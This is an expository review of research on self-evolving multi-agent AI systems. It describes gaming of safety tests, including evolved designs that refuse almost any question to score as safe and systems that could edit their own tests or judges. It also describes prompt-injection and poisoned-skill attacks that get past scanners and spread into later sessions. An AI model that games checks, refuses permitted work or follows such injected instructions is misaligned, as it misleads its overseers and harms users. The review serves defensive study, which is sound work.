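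The researchers read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved instructions for carrying out a task, such as opening a container and placing something in it, or actions that are dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something in a house. Stored successes contain far more examples of how to proceed than of when to stop.

In other cases, experience corrected the format of an agent's output, so that it could complete a task that had previously failed for technical reasons. These made up 5% of GPT-4o's cases in the browser test but 39% of Claude's in a test of household tasks. Part of the rise in attack success therefore reflects greater competence rather than weaker refusals.

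Skills saved from earlier tasks can carry harm into later sessions. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested four agent programs, all running MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods for turning past work into skills. Each sequence of 21 tasks included nine malicious ones. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session with only the saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm reappeared in the new session.

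For example, a user might ask an agent to add an automatic step that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent sends out the files again. An attacker started the problem in these tests, whereas the agents Zhao and colleagues studied became less safe after harmless work alone. Mao and colleagues also found that learning raised performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and harm on malicious tasks in 17, so a developer who compared methods only by performance would miss the harm.

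*SEABench* (2026) tests more recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5) by comparing agents that evolve with otherwise matching agents that don't. The evolving agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but self-evolution caused safety failures with all three models. These failures come from a stress test that searched for them and counted only cases where the agent that didn't evolve stayed safe. The results show that newer models can fail in this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

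These three studies make it less likely that the problem is confined to older models. But none of them repeats the AFlow experiment, so they don't show whether a strong model would still refuse harmful requests after a workflow search. It would cost little to test this directly by running the same search with a current model and measuring refusals after every round.

### Do small losses add up?

A system that keeps each change and builds on it could lose a little safety each time. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, call this "generational accumulation", where a generation is one version of the system. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's safety, then after 50 generations the system keeps:

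0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

About 60% remains, so a loss too small to notice in one comparison becomes large over many. This calculation assumes that each generation loses 1%, that every later generation inherits the loss, and that nothing restores what was lost.

There is better evidence for inheritance than for a constant loss. Lin and colleagues planted 40 attacks in Hermes, an open-source agent that modifies itself, and found that all of them persisted. However, planted attacks differ from small accidental losses, and testing whether they persist doesn't measure how fast safety declines.

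*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports refusal rates for models from three families that trained themselves for 500 steps with two different methods. The rates began at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, and levelled off at around 70–75%. Extrapolating from the early steps would have overstated the loss. For example, if a model had dropped from 97% to 80% in the first 200 steps and kept losing the same proportion every 200 steps, it would have ended at about 60%.

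It isn't clear whether the decline stops. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* predicts further losses with longer training, though the levelling off gives little support for this. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, attack success also rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level. But they reported that safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

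A constant rate fits the workflow experiment even less well. The fall from 36.3% to 5.6% over 20 rounds averages about 9% per round, but this average is meaningless if a single change caused most of the fall. For workflows, the number of rounds may matter less than whether one of them adds a step that discards refusals.

Some researchers expect systems to get worse over time even without deliberate changes. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses the term "agent drift" for a gradual decline in how agents behave and work together over long use. It reports that drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. It also reports that two-level hierarchies drifted less than deeper ones or groups of peers.

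All these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on how the simulation represents agents. Some of the comparisons are also circular. Rath uses an index to identify drifting systems, then reports that those systems have more conflicts and need more human intervention. But the index already includes disagreement between agents and how often people have to intervene. It might be useful for monitoring real systems, but the study doesn't establish that real hierarchies drift at these rates, or that deep ones drift faster.

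### Making safety part of the score

If a search loses safety because the score ignores it, the obvious fix is to score safety too. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new version must pass, although the agent it describes was scored on capability. Rosser and Foerster tried scoring safety in one version of AgentBreeder, where the search favours designs that no similar design beats on both capability and safety. The search can also make changes aimed at safety, such as adding an agent for ethical oversight.

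They ran this search for 20 generations on each of three benchmarks, with ten new designs per generation. From each run they picked the design with the best combined score, excluding those that had gamed the safety test. The table compares these designs with the highest score on each measure among the seven starting designs. Helpfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The starting designs scored between 85.2% and 87.2% on it.

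| Benchmark | Capability, best start | Capability, evolved | Safety, best start | Safety, evolved | Helpfulness, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0% | 62.0% | 40.8% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU | 81.6% | 84.0% | 40.8% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA | 32.4% | 36.8% | 40.8% | 49.2% | 86.8% |

The paper's headline result is a 79.4% average improvement in safety over the safest starting design. In percentage points, the gains were 45.2, 43.6 and 8.4. These results show that a search can find much safer arrangements without retraining the model.

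Rosser and Foerster also write that capability stayed the same or improved, but on DROP the evolved design scored 16 points below the best starting design in capability. On MMLU, the evolved design lost about ten points of helpfulness. The GPQA design lost neither capability nor helpfulness, but its safety improved much less. The DROP search also produced a design with 79.0% capability and 46.4% safety, so choosing the safer design meant giving up 17 points of capability to gain about 40 points of safety.

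A search that optimises a safety score can also exploit it. The GPQA search found a design that scored 95.2% on safety but 49.6% on helpfulness. Such designs can score well on safety by declining almost any question outside the subject they were built for. The researchers detected this only because they also measured helpfulness, which the search did not optimise.

Stored refusals have a similar drawback. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents memories of refusing harmful tasks, attack success rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. More selective methods may reduce performance less. Mao and colleagues' system removes unsafe steps from a skill and keeps the rest. It cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, and performance on harmless tasks during learning changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Performance in the new session fell, but a variant that also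 checks whether a repaired skill still works limited the change to 1.3 points and cut harm by 16.0 points.

In another experiment, Rosser and Foerster rewarded designs for both capability and unsafe answers. After ten generations, the least safe design gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the test questions, compared with 76.8% for plain step-by-step reasoning. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe designs are easier to find than safe ones, but plain step-by-step reasoning was already so unsafe that there was little room to get worse.

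The same experiment suggests that a safer system doesn't always have to be less capable. The most capable design from the search scored about the same on DROP as one of the starting designs (75.0% against 74.9%), but answered far fewer of the safety questions unsafely (26.0% against 73.6%).

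## Why is a changing hierarchy hard to oversee?

A search that scores arrangements for safety can find a safe one, but a system that keeps reorganising itself may not stay in it. Restructuring also makes it harder for the people responsible for the system to establish which arrangement is running, what each agent can reach, what caused a failure and whether a repair worked.

### Approval goes stale

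A later change can make the results of earlier tests irrelevant, as in the AFlow experiment, where refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% although the model stayed the same.

Testing every arrangement in advance isn't practical, even for a small team. If agents have distinct roles and the links must form a DAG, the number of possible topologies for *n* agents is:

a(n) = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · C(n, k) · 2ᵏ⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ · a(n − k), for k = 1 to n, with a(0) = 1

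The formula works because every DAG has at least one node with no incoming arrows. There are C(n, k) ways to choose *k* such nodes. Each of them may or may not have an arrow to each of the other n − k nodes, which gives 2ᵏ⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ possibilities, and the remaining nodes can form any smaller DAG. This counts some graphs more than once, and the alternating signs correct for that. For five agents, the terms are:

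43,440 − 16,000 + 1,920 − 80 + 1 = 29,281

Six agents can be arranged in 3,781,503 different directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). Testing every five-agent DAG would take about 22 million runs, at about 750 tasks per DAG, which is enough to detect a rise in harmful compliance from 3% to 6%.

This count overstates the problem in one way, because many of these graphs are useless and the owner only has to test the ones the system adopts. But it leaves out changes to prompts, models and tools, and a system can adopt new topologies faster than people can test them. TacoMAS, for example, can change its topology several times during a single task.

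Permissions can also become outdated. In their October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues discuss "authorization continuity", Zhang and Zhang's term for whether a permission remains valid after the agent or its circumstances change. Suppose the owners of the conference system let the venue planner pay deposits of up to €1,000, on the understanding that the checker reviews each booking. If the system then cuts the link to the checker, a €500 deposit is still within the limit, but the checker no longer reviews the booking as the owners expected. Limiting what an agent may do is therefore not enough if the permission also depended on the agents around it.

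Zhang and Zhang's analysis is mathematical and doesn't show how often permissions go stale in practice. According to Chen and colleagues, no benchmark yet measures this in deployed systems.

### One new link can open a path

A link can give an agent indirect access to something it has no permission to use. Suppose a company has a public chatbot that can call a summariser. Separately, a records agent answers questions from staff, and only this agent may open the customer database:

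```
chatbot        → summariser
records agent  → customer database
```

The system finds that summaries improve when the summariser can look up a customer's history, so it adds a link:

```
chatbot        → summariser
summariser     → records agent
records agent  → customer database
```

The database still accepts requests only from the records agent, and the chatbot has no new tools. But a visitor can now ask the chatbot to summarise customer 4821's complaints. The chatbot passes the request to the summariser, which asks the records agent for the text. This looks like an ordinary internal request, so the records agent gets the text from the database, and the summariser sends its summary back to the visitor through the chatbot. Every access check succeeds because each one covers only the immediate caller.

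The new path makes a leak possible but not certain, since any of the agents could refuse. A single link can create several such paths. If *p* is the number of agents that can reach the start of the link, including the agent there, and *q* is the number of agents and resources that the agent at the end can reach, including itself, the link creates up to p × q new connections. Here the maximum is 2 × 2 = 4. If ten public chatbots shared the summariser and the records agent could open four databases, it would be 11 × 5 = 55.

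The closest evidence comes from deliberate attacks, several of which Chen and colleagues review. Triedman and colleagues exposed multi-agent systems to malicious web content. With GPT-4o agents, the systems ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the software that coordinated the agents. The attacks could succeed even when individual agents refused the harmful action, because the coordinating software could still send the work to an agent that would do it.

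In another experiment, called ColluSkill, researchers built 200 attacks, each split across three skills. On average, 96.0% of the attacks got past six scanners that check skills for danger. The attackers had adjusted their skills using feedback from those scanners, so the rate might be lower against an unfamiliar one. Another scanner, ChainGuard, missed 22.5% of the attacks when it had full information about the skills already installed, and 69.0% when it didn't. It approved almost the same share of harmless workflows either way. Skills aren't links between agents, but the result supports the same point, that checking each part separately can miss a danger in the combination.

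A diagram of which agents call which can also omit paths of influence. Attackers can plant material in memory that several agents share, and that material can influence an agent without any malicious message passing between agents. In tests of a defence called MAPLE-Guard, such attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time on one benchmark and 34.7% on another when the defence was off.

### Blame is harder to assign after a merger

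Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure, known as failure attribution, is already difficult in systems that don't change. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, explains that a mistake often becomes visible only after it has passed through several other agents. It also notes that most methods look for a single cause, though a failure may have several.

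*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Recent models are much better at identifying the responsible agent than the exact step. The table shows results from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The short logs have nine steps on average, and the long ones have 29.

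| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These models do far better than guessing, which would find the right step about once in 29 attempts on a typical long log. But even the best model misses the right step more than 60% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log changes a model's score on the long logs by 3.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models is uncertain.

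Even with the best of three prompting methods, the seven small models that Zheng and colleagues tested found the right step in at most 17.9% of the long logs, while the leading models found it in 25.0% to 39.3%. These results suggest a bigger difference than Zheng and colleagues describe when they argue that larger models don't consistently do better, and that the leading models only modestly outperform small ones on these logs.

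Small models may also contain more information about the failure than their answers show. For Qwen 7B, a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. But the classifier had trained on logs with the right step marked, and the prompted model hadn't, so some of the difference may come from the training.

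Tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it also depends on what the log contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with the full input to each step and a description of the system. An investigating agent that could search these records identified the agent at fault 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description, its accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. With the full records and the ability to rerun the system from a suspected step, it found the right step 33.3% of the time. Human experts sometimes disagreed about the step too, and their first, independent labels had an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

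Restructuring also makes failures harder to trace. Suppose the conference system's venue planner uses an old price list on Monday, the system merges the two planners on Tuesday, and the hotel rejects the booking on Wednesday. Monday's step is logged under an agent that no longer exists, and nobody can rerun that step without a saved copy of the old agent. The merged planner may also have inherited the faulty instruction. Neither benchmark measures how much accuracy falls in such cases, because both cover only failures within a single recorded run.

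A change in topology can also change which agent is to blame for the same mistake. Under Chen, Wang and colleagues' rules, a later agent is responsible for a failure if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed it. The checker is therefore at fault for a budget error it overlooks, but if the system has already cut the link to the checker, the planner is blamed for the same error. The real cause is arguably the removal of the link, but that happened before the failed run and isn't a step in the run's log.

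A system that blames the wrong agent for a failure can then restructure itself in the wrong way. Qi and colleagues recommend using failure attribution, which identifies the agent responsible for a failure, to decide which agents and links a system should change. If a system replaced whichever agent it blamed, and identified the right one 65.9% of the time, about a third of its replacements would remove the wrong agent. In those cases, the faulty agent would stay in place, and its next failure would occur in a different topology.

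### The judge may be part of what it judges

In a self-evolving system, the judge agent may change along with the agents it assesses. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a system's work, and after a round of changes the new judge accepts 90%. The work may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient. Showing the old work to the new judge would help to distinguish these explanations. If the new judge also accepts 90% of the old work, the higher score is not evidence of improvement. But this comparison is impossible if the system has kept only its latest version.

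Chen and colleagues point out that a complete record of an agent's changes can still fail to show a decline in safety, because the standard used to select those changes may have changed too. Their example is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluator and goals can change together with the agent. Even a judge with fixed instructions can steer a system towards flaws the judge can't detect, as could happen in InfiAgent's design.

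A separate judge can also fail if it gets its information from the system. *When Context Gets Root*, a study that Chen and colleagues discuss, tested programming agents with automatic reviewers that decide whether an action may go ahead. Some reviewers correctly recognised an action as highly risky but approved it anyway, because the software around the agent had presented an attacker's text as the user's own instruction.

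Summaries can remove facts that a reviewer needs. A parent agent usually sees only a subagent's closing message, and each further layer may shorten it again. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) warn in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that condensing a conversation can drop subtle safety constraints. For example, "the client accepts this hotel if the fire certificate arrives by Friday" might become "the client accepts this hotel".

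The AuthMem-Bench experiments, also in the survey by Chen and colleagues, measured a similar loss. When an agent turns a conversation into a stored memory, it may keep a claim but lose the fact that the person who made it had no authority to give instructions. In a test of 350 pairs of cases, agents took unauthorised actions 16.9% of the time. When the memories included labels for the source's authority, the rate fell to zero, so the agents could evidently respect the limits when they had this information. Success on authorised tasks barely changed (39.7% before and 40.0% after).

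Summarising text can also create a danger that wasn't visible before. In another set of experiments, instructions scattered through a long text could be used to cause harm only after a summary brought them together. A reviewer who had approved each fragment would not have approved the combination.

Human reviewers have similar problems with approval screens. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a screen that shows one agent's general intention and one button to approve the whole sequence of actions. In that sequence, a second agent calls a payment service, a third changes a financial database and a fourth sends notifications. But if each action needs separate approval, a large hierarchy may produce so many requests that people stop reading them.

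Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to help produce their list of threats and had a specialist review it. They don't measure how often such screens lead people to approve harmful actions, so this part of the argument is plausible but untested.

### Removing a change may leave its descendants

While a change is in force, the system may use it to produce summaries, saved lessons, skills and new agents. These descendants can outlast the change. Suppose the conference system lets the venue planner skip the checker for a month. During that month, the system saves the lesson "venue bookings don't need a budget check" and copies it into the instructions of a new catering planner. The owners then notice the missing link and restore it. This corrects the topology, but the lesson is still in memory and the catering planner still follows it.

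Experiments on skills show how persistent such copies can be. In the SkillJack study, Chen and colleagues tested attacks in which an agent learns a malicious skill from a planted record of past work. In one set of tests, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through a skill still worked after the original record was gone. Safety checks detected 98.5% of the planted records but only 11.4% of the skills that agents derived from them.

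In the EVOMAL experiments, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a collection used by programming agents. The agents read them and wrote new skills that repeated the malicious pattern. Over 153 tasks, they wrote between 31 and 64 new malicious skills, depending on the model, so removing the original eight would have left most of the malicious skills in place. Both studies involved deliberate attacks, and neither shows how often an accidental change leads to later harmful ones.

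It is harder to prove that a repair works than that an attack does, because one successful attempt proves the attack, while a repair has to deal with every descendant that could still cause harm. If a bad change left 20 descendants, and a search had an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 would be only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. Some descendants are also hard to recognise, because a summary or a skill can preserve the effect of a text without any of its words.

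Chen and colleagues coded 683 papers for their survey and found little evidence on the repair of descendants, or on whether a system stays safe once it resumes adapting. Most of the work concerns what enters a system, how the system later uses it, and how to block a harmful action. The survey also grades 12 groups of benchmarks and safety tests by what they examine:

| What the tests examine | Directly | Partly | Mostly not |
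|---|---|---|---|
| Visible unsafe behaviour | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Containing the harm | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Restoring an earlier state | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Checking that a deletion worked | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Letting people challenge a decision | 0 | 0 | 12 |

These are selected studies, so the counts don't show what share of the whole field covers each stage. But the counts fit the survey's wider finding and imply that a good result on one of these benchmarks is usually weak evidence about recovery.

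A test immediately after a repair can't show whether the repair will last. The conference system cut the link to the checker because plans came out faster without it. If the owners restore the link but don't change the score, the same feedback will favour cutting it again. Chen and colleagues add that a failure after the system resumes adapting could come from a descendant the repair missed, something the system has learned since, or a change in the evaluator. These causes would be hard to tell apart without records of each version.

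Most of this evidence concerns memories and skills. Links are probably easier to restore, because a topology is a short, explicit list that software can save and compare, but it is harder to undo what agents wrote while a bad link existed.

### The case that hierarchies are easier to inspect

The alternative to a hierarchy is often one agent that works for hours in a single context, which can also be hard to inspect. Its plans, mistakes and corrections are mixed together in one long record, and it may have access to every tool throughout. A hierarchy divides the work among named agents, and software can log each call's input and output. The owner can give each agent only the tools it needs. A program can also list every path through the graph in a fraction of a second, so it could have found the route from the chatbot to the database before anyone used it. No similar program can list everything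 a single agent with the same tools might decide to do.

Qi and colleagues partly support this view. They write that central coordination makes it clearer which agent is responsible for what, and that written messages between agents are easier to inspect and debug than hidden communication. The gain from fuller logs in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also shows that good records help, but not that hierarchies are better than single agents.

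One of the three systems in that study, SWE-Agent, was a single agent, so it can be roughly compared with the two multi-agent systems. With full logs, the searching agent found the step that caused the failure in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's cases, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the multi-agent systems. A simpler method that read the log one step at a time found it in only 6.8% of SWE-Agent's cases, compared with 22.4% and 20.9%. This evidence is weak because the systems worked on different tasks and only 44 of the failures came from SWE-Agent. It suggests that dividing work among agents doesn't make failures much harder to locate, and may make them easier for simpler methods to find.

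The argument is strongest for a hierarchy that stays fixed. If the hierarchy changes, the graph helps an inspector only if it matches the version that ran and the log also covers shared files and memory. A system that restructures itself without saving its earlier versions loses much of this advantage, while a single agent with fixed instructions at least keeps the same design.

It isn't clear that any of these difficulties has yet caused a public incident. Chen and colleagues' main real-world example is the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they say that self-evolution was not the failure mechanism there. Their survey is large enough that they would probably have used a well-known incident clearly traced to self-restructuring if there had been one.

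## How can structural changes be checked, limited and undone?

Suppose the conference system has a booking agent that pays deposits from the organisers' bank account. Only the checker can call it, and the checker does so once a plan is within budget:

```
lead agent         → venue planner, programme planner
venue planner      → checker
programme planner  → checker
checker            → booking agent
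booking agent      → bank account
```

Hotels sometimes sell a room while the checker is still working, so the system proposes a new link from the venue planner directly to the booking agent. The owners can examine the proposed link on the graph, test how the system behaves with it, and try to undo the change if it causes trouble later.

### Checks on the graph

A new link from *u* to *v* keeps the graph acyclic only if no path already leads from *v* to *u*, since the link would close such a path into a loop. The link also lets every agent that can reach *u* reach everything that *v* can reach. A program can check both before anything runs:

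```
function check_link(u, v, graph, rules):
    above = u and every agent with a path to u
    below = v and everything v has a path to

    if u is in below:
        reject "loop"
    if fan_out(u) + 1 > rules.max_fan_out:
        reject "fan-out"
    if longest_path_to(u) + 1 + longest_path_from(v) > rules.max_depth:
        reject "depth"
    for each agent a in above and resource r in below:
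        if rules forbid a to reach r:
            reject "forbidden path"

    new_graph = graph with the link u → v
    for each (resource, guard) in rules.guards:
        if the lead agent reaches resource in new_graph without guard:
            reject "guard bypassed"
    accept
```

The proposed link creates no loop, because the booking agent can't call any other agent. It raises the venue planner's fan-out from one to two and doesn't make the hierarchy deeper. It opens no forbidden path, because the lead agent and the venue planner could already reach the bank account through the checker. With the link, however, they can also reach it without the checker. The final test detects this by removing the checker from the graph and searching again. If the lead agent can still reach the account, some path avoids the checker, and the program rejects the link. The test works only if the owners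 have recorded that the checker guards the account.

Other changes need more than a check on one link. Removing a link can't create a loop or a new path, so it would pass all of these tests even if it cut off a safety checker. Owners also need a list of links that must stay. Merging agents can create a loop. For example, if A calls B and B calls C, merging A with C leaves the merged agent and B calling each other. The safest method is to apply the change to a copy and check the whole graph, much as MANTA's code does for size and structure.

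These checks take a fraction of a second even for hundreds of agents, but they cover only what the graph represents. They miss a rewritten prompt, because it changes no links, and shared files can connect agents that the graph shows as unconnected. The harness also has to refuse any call that isn't in the approved graph, or the checks have no effect.

### Types and contracts

A graph can also specify what passes along each link. *MermaidFlow* (2025) describes a search for workflows written in Mermaid, a text language for drawing diagrams. Each agent's type determines what it accepts and produces, and the search may make only edits that keep the types compatible. For example, it can insert an agent between two others if the new agent accepts what the first produces and produces what the second accepts. It can delete the middle agent in a chain of three if the last agent accepts what the first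 produces.

More than 90% of the workflows found this way turned into valid code, compared with about 50% for AFlow, which edits Python directly. The method averaged 80.8% on four mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 78.7% for AFlow.

Although the paper calls the search "safety-constrained", its rules concern form. A checking program makes sure that:

- the start and end points exist and have the right type
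- every agent lies on a route from start to end
- every agent's type is on the permitted list
- a step that combines several answers has at least two inputs

None of these rules deals with permissions or harm, and the deletion rule makes a safety checker easy to remove. A checker receives a plan and passes on a plan, so the next agent will also accept a plan directly from the planner.

Types could protect the checker if checked and unchecked plans had different types and only the checker could turn an unchecked plan into a checked one. If the booking agent accepted only checked plans, the software would reject both the deletion of the checker and the proposed link from the venue planner. The types in *MermaidFlow* describe operations, such as writing code or running tests, and don't distinguish checked plans from unchecked ones.

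The method has two further gaps. If a new workflow fails the check, the model tries again, but the published procedure returns the last attempt even if every attempt fails. A language model then translates the diagram into Python, so the code that runs could differ from the diagram that passed the check.

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that generates checks along with the agents. For each task, a planner designs a directed acyclic graph in which every agent has a contract for its inputs and outputs, and criteria for judging its work. Before the agents start, software checks that each one can run, and a verifier model simulates its responses to sample inputs. During the task, the verifier checks each output before another agent receives it.

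When an output fails, the system decides where the error arose. Suppose a program should test whether two numbers are less than a certain distance apart, but the code also accepts numbers exactly that distance apart. If the agent that analysed the request missed this detail, the system reruns that agent. If the analysis was right but the programming agent didn't follow it, the system reruns only the programming agent. If no existing agent could fix the problem, the system rebuilds part of the graph.

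On the DROP reading benchmark, removing verification from the construction phase lowered the score from 82.7% to 75.6%, and removing planning lowered it to 79.2%. These are single runs with GPT-4o-mini, but they suggest the checks improve performance on ordinary tasks.

Xu and Tai measured task success, not safety. Their system writes both the agents and the criteria for checking them. If its planner omits the requirement that a deposit be refundable, both the booking agent and the check on its work may omit it too. When the system rebuilds part of the graph, it can also write new criteria, so passing them doesn't show that the new agents would have met the old ones. Generated checks help catch mistakes within a design, but the owners still need their own tests to judge the design itself.

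### The same tests before and after

If the owners never wrote the rule about bypassing the checker, the proposed link passes, but they can still run the same safety tests on the system with and without the link. The tests and the judge must be kept where the system can't edit them, or it could alter them to make a bad change pass. In the AFlow experiment described earlier, this comparison would have revealed the fall in refusals before anyone adopted the new workflow.

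Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a stricter version. The owners freeze the proposed system, draw tests that nobody used to develop it, and adopt it only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one main goal improves by a set minimum δ, compared with the current system.
- No protected ability falls by more than a set margin ε, compared with a fixed reference version.
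- Every mandatory check passes, such as limits on tools, data access and spending.

A high score can't make up for a failed mandatory check, whereas it could if safety were just one part of the score. Because the reference is fixed, small losses can't add up to more than ε until the owners replace the reference.

A system that keeps proposing changes will eventually get a harmful one approved by chance. If each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Reducing the chance for each change to 0.25% lowers the chance that any of the 20 passes to about 5%, but requires more tests.

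Lonkar calculates the uncertainty with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value by chance. Suppose the owners want to be 95% sure that the refusal rate hasn't fallen by more than three percentage points. Even if both versions refuse equally often in the tests, the number of tests they need is:

n ≥ 2 · ln(1/0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 6,700

With an error chance of 0.25% for each of 20 changes, the number of tests needed rises to about 13,300 per change, or 266,000 in total. Less cautious statistical methods need fewer tests, but a system that changes as often as TacoMAS could hardly go through this process for every change. Its owners would have to test and approve a limited range of changes in advance.

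A fixed set of tests becomes less useful each time the system learns from the results. If the set has 200 harmful requests and the system is shown which ones it failed to refuse, it might keep a prompt that describes those requests, and then refuse all 200 while treating other harmful requests as before. Even a pass or fail result provides some information, because the system can keep the variants that pass. Lonkar therefore requires fresh tests whenever the system has used earlier results to revise a proposal.

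The judge can also become less accurate. A change might lead agents to write in a style the judge rates highly, raising the score without improving the work. Lonkar suggests comparing the judge with a more trusted procedure, such as human review, on a separate sample for each proposed change. This would add considerably to the cost. Lonkar tested the statistics only in a simulation, so the method remains untried on a real agent.

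Tests cover only the situations their writers thought of. In the example, the tests might include requests to overspend, which the new arrangement refuses as often as the old one. But if no test involves a hotel that demands a non-refundable deposit before the date is settled, the link passes without being checked for that case. Lonkar's final step is a limited trial in real use, for instance on a few conferences. This limits the damage from an unexpected fault but can easily miss a rare one. If a fault affects one conference in 100, a trial of 20 conferences has an 82% chance of missing it.

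### A system that reviews its own changes

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and core code, and that has used controls of this kind for months. By 6 August 2026, one copy, called Hope, had been running for 161 days, had dealt with about 3,600 people and had used $110,600 worth of model usage. People could suggest improvements, but the agent decided which ones to make.

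Ouroboros stores its code in Git, where each saved change is called a commit. A proposed change to its own code goes through these steps:

1. Fixed code checks the version number, the size of the change and the limits on data.
2. The software calculates a fingerprint of the change, a short code that differs if anything in it differs.
3. A panel of several models reviews the change.
4. The software calculates the fingerprint again and stops if the change has altered since the review began.
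5. The software commits the change, which becomes part of the system that handles later tasks.

Ordinary editing tools can't write to the governance files. These include a constitution, a document of principles that the panel uses to review each change. In the most permissive of three modes, the agent may propose edits to protected files, subject to review. Subagents work on separate copies of the code and can't commit anything themselves. The parent agent checks which files they changed before it merges their work.

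The agent can also choose which models it runs on. A different model might refuse fewer requests, be easier for outsiders to manipulate, or cost far more, while the system looks the same to its users. Ouroboros therefore treats switching models as a configuration change that needs an audit. The agent does not control the spending limit, and a separate supervisor program handles the emergency stop before the agent can respond to it.

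Hope made 1,085 commits to its own code. Razzhigaev and colleagues also report 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing and a "recent" block rate of 63.5%. At that rate, only about 556 attempts would have passed, so the figures must cover different periods or different routes for making changes. The block rate suggests that the review isn't a formality, but judging how well it works would require knowing how many of the blocked changes were harmful and how many harmful ones passed.

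Ouroboros scored 87.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 86.7% after an audit removed a result obtained by a shortcut. But the researchers switched off self-modification for the benchmarks, so these scores don't show whether the system stays reliable as it modifies itself.

Several things went wrong during development and use:

- Hope sometimes sent the same message twice. People noticed, and the agent added a check for duplicates.
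- In earlier benchmark runs, the agent could put files on the operator's real desktop.
- After a reset of a virtual machine (a simulated computer), some runs acted on the wrong machine because the software had kept an old address.
- The deletion of almost an entire working copy of the code set off a rescue mechanism. The changes in that copy were uncommitted, so Git's history alone could not have restored them.

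Another fault kept aborting Hope's in-depth reviews of its own code. The review material had outgrown the context window, although the problem appeared to be that no model was available. The agent replaced the material with a shorter selection that favours the files with the most connections to others. This repaired the reviews but also changed what the agent's reviewers see, and they may now be more likely to miss a flaw in a file with few connections.

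Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded episode in which the agent resisted a shutdown by the operator. They acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots, and that the study followed only one line of development. The panel always reviews the change itself, but the whole codebase is reviewed only under one of the owner's settings. That wider review is especially important for structural changes, because one new link can look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't see the paths it completes.

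Restoring an earlier reviewed version needs no new review. This makes recovery faster, but the old version may contain flaws that later changes had fixed.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose the conference system adopts the new link, and the venue planner pays a non-refundable deposit of €800 for a date when the main speaker is away. The owners restore the previous topology within seconds, but the hotel keeps the money. The owners can only compensate for the payment, for example by asking for a credit towards another date.

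Restoring the system to an earlier state can repeat a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, notes that a restored agent often writes its next request slightly differently from the first time. Outside services may treat this as a new request, so the agent can pay twice or grant a permission that someone had since withdrawn. The system can prevent this by recording irreversible actions in a log that the rollback doesn't erase, and reusing the recorded result instead of acting again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any rollback mechanism.

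Reversing changes inside the system can be difficult too. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b change an agent's settings, tools, files and other parts of its harness in 600 tasks, and write a way to undo each change. The change improved the system in 478 tasks, but the undo procedure failed in 197 of these (41%).

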